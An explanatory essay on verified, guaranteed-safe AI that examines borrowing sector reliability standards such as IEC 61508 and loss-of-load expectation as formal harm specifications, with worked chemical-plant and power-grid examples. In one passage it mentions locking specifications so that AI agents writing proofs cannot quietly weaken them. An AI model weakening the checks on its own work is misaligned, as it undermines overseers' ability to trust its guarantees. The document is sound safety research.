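# Using existing sector reliability standards as harm specifications for verified AI

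## Verified AI and the need for a definition of harm

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that require an AI system to have a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a mathematical proof that the probability of a harmful event stays below a stated limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. Regulators already require rigorous safety certification for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and the paper argues that AI systems that could do comparable damage should meet standards at least as strict.

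AI developers mostly rely on testing. A dangerous output shows that a problem exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof can cover every case that a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings allows, but someone must first specify which outcomes count as harm and how often they may happen. One proposal is to take both from reliability standards that regulators already apply in sectors such as electricity, aviation and medicine.

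### The three components

A guaranteed-safe system relies on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses a power grid as an example. Suppose an AI decides when the large batteries on a grid charge and discharge. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Given the weather, the demand and the state of the power plants, it yields the voltages and reserves that follow from each decision. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, for instance that the grid always keeps a certain number of minutes of backup power. The verifier tries to prove that the AI meets the specification under all the conditions in the world model. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate that a separate and much simpler program can check. The operator then deploys the AI and keeps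 monitoring the grid, since the proof holds only while the real grid behaves as the model assumes.

A physical system often cannot meet a requirement at all times. Power plants fail and storms bring down lines whatever the batteries do, so a specification will usually limit the probability of a harmful event instead of forbidding it. Such a specification has two parts. The harm specification defines which events count as harm (here, a reserve below the required minutes), and the threshold is the highest allowed probability or rate of those events.

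Dalrymple and colleagues' definition has three conditions. The specification must encode "societal risk criteria", ideally determined by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

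In an appendix the paper puts this formally, writing a guaranteed-safe system as a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩:

- π is the AI's policy, a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action.
- m is the world model, a function from a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set instead of a single distribution leaves room for Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds themselves.
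- ψ is the safety specification, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- V is the verifier, an algorithm that computes or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in "some permissible set". The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for a human to read and check. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability, relative to the world model, is no higher than the verifier's figure.

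This mathematics does not determine what ψ measures or which values are permissible. The first condition covers both by requiring the specification to encode societal risk criteria. Ideally, these criteria come from deliberation, but the wording does not rule out other sources. A regulator's existing standard is an obvious candidate.

### Why harm is hard to define

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is a vague term and that people disagree about edge cases. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it and their situation, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult when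 nobody can interpret the network's inner workings.

The paper offers a general definition of harm built on causal models, which are networks of variables with equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. The modeller assigns each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and sets a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it both led to an outcome with a lower utility than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

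Suppose an AI chooses a drug dose that leaves the patient with a utility of 0.6, when a different dose would have produced 0.8. If the default is what an untreated patient could expect, say 0.4, the AI did no harm. If the default is what ordinary specialist care achieves, say 0.7, the same dose harmed the patient. The pharmacology is identical in both cases. Choosing the default is a value judgement about what counts as harm, how much of it is acceptable and who may bear it, which facts alone cannot settle. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point, and say that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

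Defining harm is much easier within a single domain. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications, such as requiring a robot to avoid collisions or a machine to stay within a safe operating region. For automated medical research, the paper suggests limiting how potent the AI's molecules could be as pathogens or toxins. Specifying the whole system rather than its parts also helps. Nobody has formally defined correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but it is possible to define safe driving for the car as a whole. The paper grades specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, while level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.

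The narrow specification is easier partly because it leaves things out. It uses minutes of backup power as a proxy for how well households, hospitals and railways are protected from a blackout, and such a proxy can stop reflecting that protection once an AI optimises for it. Somebody also had to choose which quantity to protect and at what level. Working in a single domain makes that choice manageable, and somebody may already have made it.

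### Why the specification now carries more of the burden

For most of the history of formal verification, writing the proofs took the most work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives this as the reason formal methods were uncommon in industry, even among engineers working on medical devices and aircraft. AI has reduced that work, at least for software. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software along with the material needed to prove things about it. An automatic prover then discharged 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that must hold for the guarantee to stand. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros in usage fees. One of them, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, took roughly six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to do comparable work. Philipp estimates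 the overall saving at a factor of 20 to 40, based on that one comparison. For most of the modules, the proofs rule out run-time errors such as memory overflows but do not show that the code computes the right thing.

In two of Philipp's failures, the agent's code passed every proof obligation but was still wrong. One module implemented SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, which derives its encryption keys by hashing several fields in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the fields. The opening exchange between the two computers succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. No proof covered the order of the fields because the specification didn't include it. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoder that was right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values for the larger versions exposed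 the mistake.

In both cases there was something outside the proof to check against. The SSH standard fixes the order of the fields, and OpenSSH follows it. A specification of acceptable harm has no such external reference unless somebody supplies one, which is a large part of why an existing sector standard is attractive.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) also observes that a proof checker will reject a bad proof but cannot catch a mistake in the specification. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) expects specification review to become the bottleneck as machine-generated code grows, and warns that such review is scarce, requires expertise and goes unrewarded. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the proofs and code while humans review only the specifications. The system locks each specification after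 review so that the agents cannot quietly weaken it, but Philipp acknowledges that the locked specification may itself be wrong.

The agency running the largest public effort to build guaranteed-safe AI has drawn the same conclusion. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In 2024 ARIA set out to train specialised AI models that would build controllers and prove them safe, and to demonstrate one in a physical setting such as a power grid. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped the training work because general AI models improved faster than expected. ARIA then cancelled the second round of physical applications in favour of general proof tools and cybersecurity, where its *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight projects sharing £22 million.

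Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and these are what people most need to understand and audit. Specifications, she writes, reflect choices about acceptable levels of risk and trade-offs between competing preferences, and the people they affect should inform those choices. She judges success by whether specifications come defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection. Making proofs easier to produce does not help meet that test. It removes labour that used to be needed between writing a specification and deploying a system, so a system with a poorly chosen limit can be deployed sooner, and with a certificate that it meets its specification.

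### The proposal to borrow

Regulators have already set many limits on harm, and an AI developer could adopt one of these instead of choosing its own. This idea recurs in writing on guaranteed-safe AI, but it is seldom worked out as a procedure. In his 2025 essay, Dalrymple, who directed the ARIA programme at the time, describes domain experts working with AI to translate "real-world safety requirements" into precise equations. His examples are a minimum voltage and a minimum duration of backup power. He also presents nuclear power as a model, where standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. He cites this figure as evidence that an industry can state a tolerable risk as a number and hold its systems to it. He does not propose it for the grid.

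ARIA's funding calls went somewhat further. The call for sector applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), asked teams in fields such as energy, transport and health to write models and specifications by hand or identify existing ones. A second call that year, on the social side of the programme, discussed societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents may happen against the number of deaths they cause. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) notes that nuclear energy and aviation commonly use these curves, and expresses interest in adapting them for high-stakes AI. It also asks for new ways for representative groups to deliberate about acceptable risk, so the agency was pursuing both existing limits and new ones. Work on the risks of general-purpose AI draws on the same sectors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a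 billion flight hours as an example of an established criterion.

An inherited standard is an existing sector standard used as the safety specification of an AI system. It can supply both the harm specification and the threshold, in terms the sector's engineers already know how to measure. It also keeps these choices away from the company that wants to deploy the AI, which would have an interest in a lenient threshold.

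On one reading, borrowing an existing standard avoids the value judgement. A legitimate authority has already weighed the harm against the cost of preventing it, and the public has lived with the result, so the AI developer only has to show, through modelling and proof, that the new system stays within the same limit. Dalrymple and colleagues lend this reading some support when they argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and outside observers can examine and challenge the assumptions behind a developer's claim to meet society's risk thresholds.

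On the other reading, borrowing a standard hides an earlier value judgement. Particular people chose the number for a particular kind of system, perhaps under cost pressures or technical limits that have since changed. In a formal specification it looks like a physical constant, and whoever picks the standard has still decided that it suits an AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) offers support for both readings. It warns that where no democratic process has set risk thresholds for AI, technologists end up deciding how much risk is tolerable, including how many deaths, which is a reason to prefer a regulator's number to a developer's. But it also insists that nobody can judge the safety of an AI system apart from a specific use and context, which is a reason to doubt a borrowed standard, since it is by definition used outside the context it was written for.

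The choice between these readings depends on who set the number in each standard, what evidence they used, which harms the number leaves out, and whether the reasons for it still hold once an AI is making the decisions.

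## From a regulatory standard to a formal specification

Regulators write standards for engineers and inspectors, who fill any gaps with their own judgement, but a verifier can only evaluate mathematical statements. Translating a standard into a formal specification therefore means expressing each of its parts mathematically, which is not possible for some parts.

IEC 61508 is a convenient example because the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it as a general standard for electrical and computer-based safety systems, from which other committees could develop standards for their own industries. Part 5, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), explains how to turn a tolerable level of harm into a requirement on one piece of equipment. *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025), a draft revision from the European electrotechnical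 standards body CENELEC, keeps the numerical method.

In a hypothetical chemical plant, the pressure in a vessel climbs to a dangerous level about once in ten years. Sensors detect the rise, an AI decides whether to act, and two valves cut off the supply. If this protective function fails, the vessel ruptures. The regulator tolerates 5 ruptures in 100,000 years of operation.

### The fields of a standard

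A reliability standard has to settle seven things before anyone can prove that a system meets it.

| Field | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Which outcome counts | The vessel ruptures |
| Exposure unit | What the rate is per | One year of operation |
| Threshold | The highest permitted rate | 5 in 100,000 |
| Population | Whose risk enters the average | Everyone who lives near the plant |
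| Conditions | When the limit applies | Technicians test the valves every year |
| Exclusions | Which harms and causes do not count | Sabotage, needless shutdowns |
| Evidence | What an assessor accepts as proof | Component failure data, test records |

People usually quote only the threshold, but it means little without the other fields. According to the IEC, whether a risk is tolerable depends on the severity of the injury, how many people are exposed, and how often and for how long. It also depends on those people's views, regulators' guidelines, expert advice and the law. A threshold set for one population and one set of conditions may therefore be wrong for another.

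Exclusions are easy to miss because they are often part of the calculation method. Engineers who apply IEC 61508 sort equipment failures into dangerous ones, which stop the protective function from working when the plant needs it, and safe ones, such as a valve that closes for no reason. *SIL Calculations* (2024), from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives an example in which each valve assembly has, per million hours, 3.9 safe failures and 2.1 dangerous failures that go undetected until the next test. The safe failures do not enter the result. Leaving them out is reasonable if a needless closure only reduces production, but less reasonable if the plant also heats a hospital.

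Assessors accept different evidence for hardware and software. For hardware, they rely on failure data and periodic tests. For software, developers follow a more rigorous process and verify more deeply as the consequences of a malfunction grow (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). A mathematical proof could replace much of this evidence.

### The formula

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic as one language for safety specifications. It can express how likely a system is to reach a certain kind of state. In this language, the regulator's limit becomes:

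P≤p [ F≤T h ]

In words, the probability that the harmful event occurs within time T is at most p. The symbols work as follows:

- h is true in every state of the world model that counts as harm, here every state with a ruptured vessel.
- F means "at some point in the future".
- ≤T adds a deadline, so F≤T h is true of any course of events in which h becomes true within T. Here T is one year.
- P≤p is true if the courses of events that satisfy the bracket have a total probability of at most p. Here p is 0.00005.

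In the notation of the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, ψ(π, m) is the probability of the event in the bracket under the policy π and the world model m, and the permissible set runs from 0 to p. If the world model supplies a set of distributions, ψ must be the highest probability that any of them assigns to the event.

Standards usually state a rate, while the formula uses a probability. If harmful events arrive independently at a constant rate r, then p = 1 − e^(−rT), which is approximately rT for rare events. The plant's limit therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.00005 over one year, or about 0.001 over twenty. These limits are not interchangeable, because the twenty-year one would accept a controller that concentrated all its risk in the first month.

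IEC 61508 uses an average over time. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics behind the standard, quotes a note that the failure probability of a periodically tested system follows a saw-tooth curve. It is lowest just after a test and highest just before the next. A formula that imposed the average limit at every moment would be stricter than the standard, so whoever translates the standard has to choose the averaging period. The formula also doesn't distinguish one harmful event from ten, so a limit on the expected number of events or hours of harm needs a different formula.

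The formula includes only the event (h), the exposure unit (T) and the threshold (p). The conditions move into the world model, where a reader of the formula cannot see them, and the verifier replaces the evidence. The exclusions disappear, because any state that h does not cover counts as safe, whether the regulator left it out on purpose or nobody thought of it.

The formula also leaves out how risk is distributed across the population. Suppose 100 people live near the plant and each rupture kills one of them. If all are equally likely to be killed, each faces a risk of 5 in 10 million per year. If the danger falls entirely on the person who lives beside the vessel, that person's risk is 100 times higher. Both cases satisfy the formula. A specification could protect individuals by repeating the formula for each person, with a separate h and a lower p, but the standard would have to set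 that lower limit.

The formal specification also omits the duty to do better than the threshold. IEC illustrates tolerable risk with a principle from British regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable in any ordinary circumstance. Below a much lower limit, the regulator asks for no further improvement. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reduction is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The formula has only one threshold, p, so a controller with a rupture rate of 4.9 in 100,000 passes even if a cheap extra sensor would halve that rate.

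### Dividing the limit among the parts

The regulator limits ruptures at the plant, but the proof concerns one controller inside it. Engineers bridge the gap by apportionment, which divides the limit for the whole system among its parts. IEC starts with this formula:

PFDavg ≤ Ft / Fnp

PFDavg is the average probability that the protective function fails when it is needed. Ft is the tolerable frequency of the harmful event, and Fnp is its frequency with no protection. For the plant, Ft / Fnp = 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005, so the protective function may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands.

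IEC 61508 groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). One scale, for failures per demand, applies to functions that rarely have to act. Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, defines this as at most one demand a year and at most twice the frequency of testing, so a function that acts once in ten years and is tested yearly qualifies. The other scale applies to functions that act more often or continuously.

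| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The plant needs SIL 3, but that level covers a range of failure probabilities, some of which are too high for this plant. A function that fails on 9 in 10,000 demands falls within SIL 3, yet it would allow 9 ruptures in 100,000 years, almost twice what the regulator tolerates. A formal specification should therefore use the required probability of failure on demand instead of the SIL.

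The next step is to divide the 5 in 10,000 among the sensors, the AI and the valves. For rare failures the probabilities simply add up, since the function fails if any of the three does. The 61508 Association works through a similar design, with three pressure sensors, a conventional logic unit and two valves:

- The sensors fail on 2.36 in 10,000 demands.
- The logic unit fails on 0.019 in 10,000.
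- The valves fail on 10.5 in 10,000.

The total is 12.9 failures per 10,000 demands, which meets only SIL 2. The valves alone exceed twice the plant's allowance, mostly because the calculation assumes that one in ten undetected failures disables both valves at once. Replacing the logic unit with a provably perfect AI would reduce the total by about 0.15 percent. The assumed conditions have a far larger effect. The total rises to 33.9 per 10,000 when the calculation allows for tests that miss some faults and for more failures with a shared cause.

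Suppose the engineers improve the hardware until the sensors and valves together fail on 4 in 10,000 demands. The AI may then fail on 1 in 10,000. If they could get the hardware down to 2 in 10,000, the AI could fail on 3 in 10,000. This split depends largely on which part is cheapest to improve, since the limit on ruptures does not determine it. Some sectors set the split by convention. Aviation, for example, assumes 100 failure conditions per aircraft.

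This arithmetic is harder to apply to an AI, partly because the standard defines failure on demand as unavailability, the share of time the equipment cannot respond. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that this figure can be zero for software that often gives the wrong answer, because a running program is always available. An AI could therefore meet the threshold as written just by staying online, so the specification has to count wrong responses as well as missing ones.

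The parts must also fail independently. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reprints guidance from the IEC, warns that multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability gives the true rate of harm only if the protection is adequately independent of the system that runs the plant. If one AI both ran the plant and protected it, the same misreading could let the pressure rise and keep the valves open. In the worst case, every demand would end in a rupture, and ruptures would occur at 2,000 times the tolerable rate.

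A second copy of the AI would not help much. The standard classes all software failures as systematic, meaning that they come from the design, and IEC notes that duplicating identical hardware does little against such failures. Two copies of a neural network give the same wrong answer to the same reading. The AI's failure rate therefore depends on how often the plant produces readings that the AI mishandles, and a claim that the AI stays within its share of the limit may stop being true if the plant changes.

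The required level also depends on the AI's role. If the AI runs the plant and a separate system protects the vessel, the AI affects how often that system must act. An AI that pushed the pressure to a dangerous level every five years instead of every ten would halve the protective system's permitted failure probability. If the AI controls the pressure continuously and nothing else can stop its errors from causing a rupture, there is no demand rate to divide the limit by. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of this continuous mode. The limit of 5 in 100,000 per year then becomes about 5.7 dangerous failures per billion hours, so the AI needs SIL 4, a higher level than before even though the tolerable harm is the same.

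### Absolute limits and added risk

IEC 61508 sets an absolute limit in this example, because the rupture rate with all protection in place must stay below 5 in 100,000 per year. Ammann gives another form as an example in the ARIA thesis, an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to a counterfactual in which the AI does nothing. If Pπ is the probability of harm within T under the AI's policy, and P0 is the probability if the AI does nothing, the two requirements are:

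- Absolute limit: Pπ ≤ p
- Limit on added risk: Pπ − P0 ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest increase that the specification allows. The limit on added risk compares two possible futures, so the earlier formula cannot express it on its own. Both probabilities must use the same assumptions about the plant, or a difference in the assumed demand rate would be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

The standard supplies the numbers for both forms, since it requires an estimate of the harm without protection as well as a tolerable rate. The same controller can fail one form and pass the other. Suppose the vessel would rupture once in ten years with no protection, and the protective function, including the AI, fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. The vessel then ruptures at a rate of 10 in 100,000 per year, which is twice the absolute limit, so the system fails the absolute form. If δ is 5 in 100,000, it passes the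 other form easily, because the AI removes 99.9 percent of the risk.

The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the plant already has conventional protection that fails on 4 in 10,000 demands, doing nothing means 4 ruptures in 100,000 years, so the AI adds 6 and fails. If the plant would stay shut without the AI, doing nothing carries no risk of rupture, so the AI adds the full 10 and also fails. Choosing the default in a definition of harm raises the same difficulty, which engineering cannot resolve.

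An absolute limit protects the neighbours whatever the source of the danger, but it can rule out a controller that would prevent nearly every rupture at a plant that will run anyway. A limit on added risk covers only the risk the controller adds, but these additions can accumulate. Ten systems that each add 4 in 100,000 would all pass, while together they would add eight times the tolerable rate. If p and δ are the same number, every controller that meets the absolute limit also meets the limit on added risk, but some controllers meet only the limit on added risk. A developer who can choose the form of the limit can therefore loosen a standard without changing its number.

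### Harm without failure

IEC 61508 defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function, or operation in any way other than as required. Under this definition, harm from a system that works as required is not a failure. The standard's subject is "functional safety", which it defines as the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems functioning correctly (definition reproduced in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*).

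Suppose the designers had chosen to relieve the pressure by venting gas, and the gas had drifted over a nearby school. The sensors, the AI and the valves would all have done what the design required, so the event would add nothing to the failure rate. McDermid and colleagues write that safety engineering traditionally focused on failures and implicitly assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Autonomous vehicles made that assumption hard to defend, and the car industry now has a separate standard for the safety of the intended function.

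Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. They attribute the accidents to the requirements themselves, and cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose requirements did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They also compare guaranteed-safe AI with the eight steps of conventional safety engineering and find that it addresses three: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. It does not explicitly cover the steps they consider most important and failure-prone: searching for hazards, checking that the requirements deal with all of them, and making the overall safety argument.

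With a trained AI, it can be unclear what "as required" means. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) describes a gap between what people intend an AI to do and the concrete specifications that developers work from, which makes it hard to set requirements to test against. Habli also points to harm that people intend and accept. A surgeon's incision injures the patient, so a specification that counted every injury as harm would forbid surgery.

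Whoever translates the standard must therefore decide whether h describes equipment failure or harm to people. If h means failure, the threshold still applies to the quantity the regulator had in mind, but venting gas over the school does not count. Defining h as harm to people would include the gas, but the regulator never considered whether 5 in 100,000 was the right limit for that harm. A plant that vents gas over the school once in ten years would exceed the limit 2,000 times over, even if every component worked perfectly. The developer would then have to change the design or ask the regulator for a separate limit on harm to people, which the existing standard does not contain.

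## Electricity: the loss-of-load expectation

The loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of days or hours per year in which available electricity supply falls short of demand. Planners have used it for more than 70 years to decide how much generating capacity a grid needs. In much of North America the limit is 0.1 days per year, which engineers usually call "one day in ten years". A related measure, expected unserved energy (EUE), is the expected amount of electricity demanded but not delivered in a year. LOLE is an obvious candidate for an inherited standard because planners already calculate it from a probabilistic model and compare it with an official limit.

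### Calculating LOLE and EUE for a small grid

Suppose a grid has three 100-megawatt (MW) generators. Each is out of service on 1 percent of days, independently of the others, and an outage lasts the whole day. Demand is 180 MW for four hours every evening and 90 MW for the other twenty hours.

The calculation starts from a list of the possible outages and their probabilities. Iowa State University's *Effective load carrying capacity*, a set of course notes, calls this list a capacity outage probability table. For the small grid it looks like this, with the resulting shortfalls added:

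| Generators out | Supply left | Probability | Evening shortfall | Shortfall at other hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 MW | 0.970299 | None | None |
| 1 | 200 MW | 0.029403 | None | None |
| 2 | 100 MW | 0.000297 | 80 MW | None |
| 3 | 0 MW | 0.000001 | 180 MW | 90 MW |

A day has a shortfall if at least two generators are out, which has a probability of 0.000298. The three results follow from the table:

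- LOLE in days: 365 × 0.000298 = 0.109 days per year.
- LOLE in hours: 365 × (4 × 0.000298 + 20 × 0.000001) = 0.442 hours per year.
- EUE: 365 × (4 × 80 × 0.000297 + (4 × 180 + 20 × 90) × 0.000001) = 35.6 megawatt-hours (MWh) per year, or 0.0039 percent of annual demand.

Whether this grid is reliable enough depends on where it is. Rocha Garrido's *Education* (2022), a presentation for the American grid operator PJM, lists the limits that several operators use. EirGrid/SONI's *Options for the I-SEM Capacity Adequacy Standard* (2015) gives the Irish limit. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021), a note on behalf of a working group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the British one.

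| Where | Limit | Small grid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, New York, New England | 0.1 days per year | 0.109 | Fails |
| Southwest Power Pool (central US) | 2.4 hours per year | 0.442 | Passes |
| Great Britain | 3 hours per year | 0.442 | Passes |
| Ireland (in 2015) | 8 hours per year | 0.442 | Passes |
| Eastern Australia | 0.002 percent of annual energy | 0.0039 | Fails |

### Why 0.1 days is not 2.4 hours

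The limit of 2.4 hours per year is a different standard from 0.1 days per year, even though a tenth of a day is 2.4 hours. Stephen and colleagues explain that LOLE counts the periods in which a shortfall occurs at some point, and does not measure how long the shortfalls last. A day with a twenty-minute shortfall therefore counts the same as a day with no power at all.

The daily limit allows an average of one shortfall day in ten years, with between 1 and 24 hours of shortfall on that day. The hourly limit allows 24 hours of shortfall in ten years, which could fall on 24 different days. The two limits are equivalent only if every shortfall lasts from midnight to midnight. Otherwise the hourly limit is looser, and an exact conversion requires data on how shortfalls cluster.

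PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, has calculated the relationship for its own system. According to Rocha Garrido, an LOLE of 0.1 days per year corresponded to about 0.358 hours and 1,007 MWh of shortfall per year. A day with a shortfall therefore averaged about 3.6 hours of it, at an average depth of about 2,800 MW. If PJM had converted 0.1 days to 2.4 hours, it would have allowed almost seven times as many hours of shortfall.

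The relationship also changes over time. Rocha Garrido expects that as wind, solar and batteries grow, the hours that correspond to 0.1 days will fall while the unserved energy stays about the same, so shortages will be deeper. A planner could meet the 1960s limit exactly and still have a different pattern of blackouts from the one that earlier planners accepted.

### LOLE as a formal specification

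The formula for the pressure vessel limited the probability of at least one rupture. LOLE limits an expected count, so it needs another form. Let D be demand and A the available supply in a given hour. For each day d, let s_d equal 1 if D exceeds A in any hour of that day, and 0 otherwise. The North American standard becomes:

E[ s_1 + s_2 + … + s_365 ] ≤ 0.1

E is the expected value under the AI's policy and the world model. Probabilistic model checkers, which verify such statements automatically, can handle this form by counting each shortfall day as 1 and bounding the expected total. The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires a number between 0 and 1, so the verifier would divide the expected total by 365 to get the average daily probability of a shortfall and compare it with 0.000274.

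Limiting the probability that a year contains any shortfall would be a different standard from limiting LOLE. Suppose one grid has a single shortfall day every ten years, while another has a three-day shortage every thirty. Both have an LOLE of 0.1 days per year, but the chance that a given year contains a shortfall is about 1 in 10 for the first grid and 1 in 30 for the second. Stephen and colleagues, who mention that planners in the Pacific Northwest count shortfall years, consider it equally legitimate to count years, days or hours as long as a study states which it uses.

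The condition "D exceeds A" also needs a definition. Stephen and colleagues observe that insufficient supply can mean a loss of service, emergency measures such as paying certain customers to use less, or even extremely high market prices. EirGrid/SONI, the operators of the Irish grid, note that luck or emergency measures can spare a grid from any substantial disconnections in a particular year. An engineer who writes the formula must choose among these meanings, and a verifier cannot check whether the choice matches the regulator's.

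Much of what the standard requires then depends on the world model. In the small grid, suppose that on one day in a hundred, at random, the evening peak reaches 210 MW instead of 180 MW. A single outage is then enough to cause a shortfall on that day, and LOLE roughly doubles from 0.109 to 0.216 days per year, even though the generators are the same. If planners know only that such peaks occur on between 0 and 1 percent of days, a sound verifier must use 0.216, because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the world model. A planner who uses a single best estimate could report a much lower figure for the same grid, so the proof would apply the standard more strictly than the planner does.

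### Planning years ahead and controlling in real time

Utilities calculate LOLE to decide which power stations and batteries to build, often several years in advance. An AI that runs a grid from second to second has to work with the equipment already built and stay within operating limits. A.D. Little's *SPS Effects On Electric Industry* (1977), a consultancy's study of how satellite solar power would affect utilities, lists planning and operating requirements separately. One requirement is to have enough capacity to keep the loss-of-load probability within its design level. Others are that the grid survive the sudden failure of a large power station or power line without further outages, and that it recover quickly from a complete breakdown.

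A real-time specification would therefore look more like this:

G ( frequency within limits, and voltage within limits at every point, and both still within limits after the loss of any one component )

G means "at every moment". In Britain, for example, the frequency must normally stay within 1 percent of 50 hertz. The third condition is the N−1 criterion, which requires a grid of N components to keep working with one missing. A controller can check all three against the current state of the grid, while an expected number of shortfall days only makes sense over a long period.

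Meeting one specification does not guarantee meeting the other. A grid can have ample capacity and still collapse because a line trips and voltages run out of control. A controller can also hold the frequency steady by disconnecting a city whenever supply runs low, since cutting demand restores the balance as effectively as raising supply. An AI specification that included only the operating limits would therefore omit the harm that LOLE is meant to prevent.

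LOLE can still set a requirement for an AI that controls part of a grid's supply. Suppose a battery that can deliver 100 MW for the four evening hours replaces one of the small grid's generators, and an AI decides when it charges. The AI sometimes misjudges the day and leaves the battery empty in the evening, with probability e. A shortfall occurs if both generators are out, which has a probability of 0.0001, or if exactly one is out and the battery is empty, which has a probability of 0.0198 × e. The LOLE limit then becomes:

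365 × (0.0001 + 0.0198 × e) ≤ 0.1

This gives e ≤ 0.0088, so the AI may leave the battery empty on about three evenings a year. If better maintenance halved the generators' outage rate to 0.5 percent, the AI could leave it empty on about nine. As with the pressure vessel, the AI's share depends on the quality of the equipment around it. The calculation also assumes that the battery is no more likely to be empty when a generator is out, although an AI might drain it early during an outage.

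### What grid projects in verified AI specify

Research on AI for grids mostly works with operating limits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) covers AI that reroutes power and adjusts generators in real time. The physical constraints are the heat limits of power lines, voltage bounds and islanding, in which part of the grid separates from the rest. Standard reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding good outcomes, does not guarantee that the AI will respect these limits during a rare disturbance, so the paper adds a runtime shield, a separate layer that enforces them while the AI operates.

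ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funded SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project that is closer to verification. It studies AI that coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. Together these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations, but there are too many for one central computer to direct. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, grid operators have not adopted AI for this purpose because it lacks safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the laboratory's page, lists three objectives: a graded series of test problems, a software platform, and requirements to guide the development of ARIA's "gatekeeper", the system meant to check other AI.

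One of its main outputs so far is a training method, described in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026). *GradMAP* simulates 1,000 homes, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator, on a standard model of a local electricity network. A separate small neural network controls each device and receives only local information, such as the time, the price, the device's state and the voltage at that home.

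The specification mainly requires that voltages stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value and that each device stay within its own limits, such as a minimum battery charge at the end of the day. Zhou and colleagues leave out limits on line currents because they consider voltage to be usually the binding constraint in such networks, but they say current limits would be easy to add.

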